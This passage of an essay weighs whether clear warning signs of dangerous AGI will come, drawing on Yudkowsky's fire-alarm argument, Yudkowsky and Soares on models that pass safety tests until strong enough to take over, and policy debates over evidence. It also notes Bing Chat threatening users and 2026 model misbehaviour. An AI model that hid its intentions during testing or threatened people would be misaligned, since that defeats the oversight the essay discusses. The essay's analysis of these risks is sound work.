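Some people therefore doubt that any warning sign will persuade enough people in time. The best-known statement of this view is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

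Yudkowsky points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is. People leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, will have no equivalent of a fire alarm. He expects signs that AGI is coming, but thinks people will always be able to argue about what those signs mean.

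Progress can surprise even the people responsible for it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Each achievement is also ambiguous. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought.

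Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists offered tentative answers. One answer was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50% and 60%, and within months another system reached about 70%.

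The Wright and Fermi examples are less convincing than they look, because Yudkowsky chose them for being striking. A fair test would also count the inventors who wrongly thought success was near. Events in 2026 give his prediction mixed support. OpenAI paused work and shelved a release after its models misbehaved, so some warnings changed decisions. But developers still had not agreed on a common limit by early December.

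A reader of the fire alarm essay suggested that governments could choose a sign in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and rehearse the response, since people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. This would not make the sign better evidence, but it would deal with the fear of being the only one to react.

### From weak systems to strong ones

An indicator that everyone accepts could still measure the wrong thing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that safety in weak AI systems may not carry over to strong ones. Developers can test and correct an AI only while it is too weak to overpower humanity. Their methods must then work on the first system that is strong enough, because nobody will be left to learn from a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to building a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but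 cannot retrieve for repairs after launch.

In the earlier tests, a weak system has nothing to gain from trying to take over, so a system that would never try and one that would try given a good chance may behave the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares think that dangerous models pass these tests almost as often as safe ones, so by Bayes' rule even a long series of passes is weak evidence that a model is safe. Their claim is also a case of extremal Goodhart, because the relationship between test results and safety may not hold at a level of power that nobody has observed.

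A good record can also mislead in more ordinary engineering. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth in 1986. By the formula for clean test runs, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

Challenger's engineers had found damage to the rocket seals after earlier flights, and on the night before the disaster some of them argued against launching in the cold. The case therefore supports choosing better indicators, such as seal damage rather than the number of successful launches, as much as it supports distrusting indicators.

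### Three replies

One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that progress will be gradual enough for testing to keep up. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defers some risks, predicting that people will foresee them before they cause harm as long as safety research speeds up along with everything else. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers never have to extrapolate far from what they have tested.

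The strength of this argument depends on how progress happens. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on a breakthrough that arrives this way, no trend will show that it is close. Trends should give some notice if AGI depends instead on many small improvements, as they have for most abilities that researchers have tracked. Even then, opportunities can appear suddenly while abilities grow smoothly. A system slightly too weak to escape human control may score almost the same on every test as one just strong enough to escape, but only the stronger system would gain by trying.

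Smaller failures may also teach people what they need to know before a large one. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence about how AI systems go wrong, but it came from systems too weak to overpower anyone, so it cannot provide evidence about a failure that only a much stronger system could cause. One reader suggested that an "AI Chernobyl" might provide the missing warning, but conceded that a global catastrophe could happen without one.

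A third objection is that the pessimists' theory is itself untested intuition. In a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued in his post "Test Near, Apply Far" that new abstractions are too easy to invent, so people should check them on familiar cases before relying on them for unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky has had no more feedback on AI takeovers than the experts he criticises, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition count against him too.

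He could reply that asking for tests on familiar cases assumes that unfamiliar ones will resemble them, which is the point in dispute. Formal theory may not settle the matter either. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. It considers which mathematical models could provide any evidence about whether this is true, and raises the possibility that current science cannot detect the danger even if it is real.

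Under Bayes' rule, the probability of danger before a test must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a failure would raise the probability, a pass must lower it, at least slightly. People who treat misbehaviour in today's models as a warning must therefore accept good behaviour as some reassurance, and vice versa.

### Evidence-based policy and its critics

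Governments have to decide what to do while this argument continues. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from AI and said regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. That year Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued with 16 co-authors that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

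In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group of researchers proposed that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. They want governments to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. They also acknowledge that people have misused calls for evidence, as when tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to delay regulation.

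Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased, in part because companies control so much of it. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Companies also have a legal reason not to record dangers, since an opposing lawyer can use the documents in court. A government that acts only on existing evidence therefore gives companies some control over when it acts.

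Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 article because five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to read an argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong. The 2025 proposals do list their authors' company roles.

Some harms are also much easier to count than others. Researchers can check whether a language model makes openly hostile statements about a group, and developers can train it not to. The same model may still associate some groups with worse qualities in ways that are harder to detect. Regulators who respond only to what researchers have measured will tend to neglect these associations. Dobbe has a related complaint about the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which did not explain how its writers chose the risks to include or how complete their list was.

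The incidents of 2026 strongly support the claim about company control, as nobody outside the companies knew about some of them for months. The comparison with tobacco is weaker. Casper and colleagues compare recent statements about AI with similar old ones about tobacco and climate change, but people who ask for more evidence are sometimes right, and they would say similar things.

### Acting early or late

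Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on weak evidence may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly says that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but that waiting for conclusive evidence is not an option when the harm could be severe.

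Waiting for more evidence has value only if the evidence could change the decision. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Passing the test above would lower that estimate to 8.6%, and failing it would raise it to 31%. If the regulator would restrict the model at any probability above 5%, the test is not worth waiting for, because either result would lead to a restriction. If the threshold is 20%, a failure would change the decision, and the regulator has to weigh that benefit against the harm the model might do in the meantime. "We need more evidence" is therefore a much better argument when the person making it can say which result would lead to which action.

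Casper and colleagues offer a partial solution by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing information.

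They propose 15 goals for such rules, including requiring developers to register their most advanced systems, let outsiders assess the risks, and report serious incidents. Another goal is to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed allowed this in February 2025.

Bommasani's group supports many of the same measures as Casper and colleagues. It favours testing before release, and disclosing how much access the testers had and whether the developer paid them. It would also monitor harm after release and legally protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. The main difference is that Casper and colleagues would make risk assessments compulsory, while Bommasani's group would require companies to disclose more but speaks of giving them incentives to test. Despite this difference, Bommasani and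 Casper both helped to write Bengio's 2026 report.

Bommasani's group also favours plans that set out in advance which evidence would lead to which response. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Such a plan would give regulators something like the fire drill that Yudkowsky's reader proposed.

Process rules place a burden on developers, which Casper and colleagues consider light because the leading companies have already promised to do much of the required work. This reasoning applies less to a small developer that has made no such promises. Process rules may also reward paperwork, as critics say scorecards do. Casper and colleagues would counter this by opening the documents to the public and the courts, so that people with different interests could check them.

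Yudkowsky and Soares would consider all of this insufficient. They want an international halt to the development of superintelligence because they believe humanity would not survive failing the most important test.
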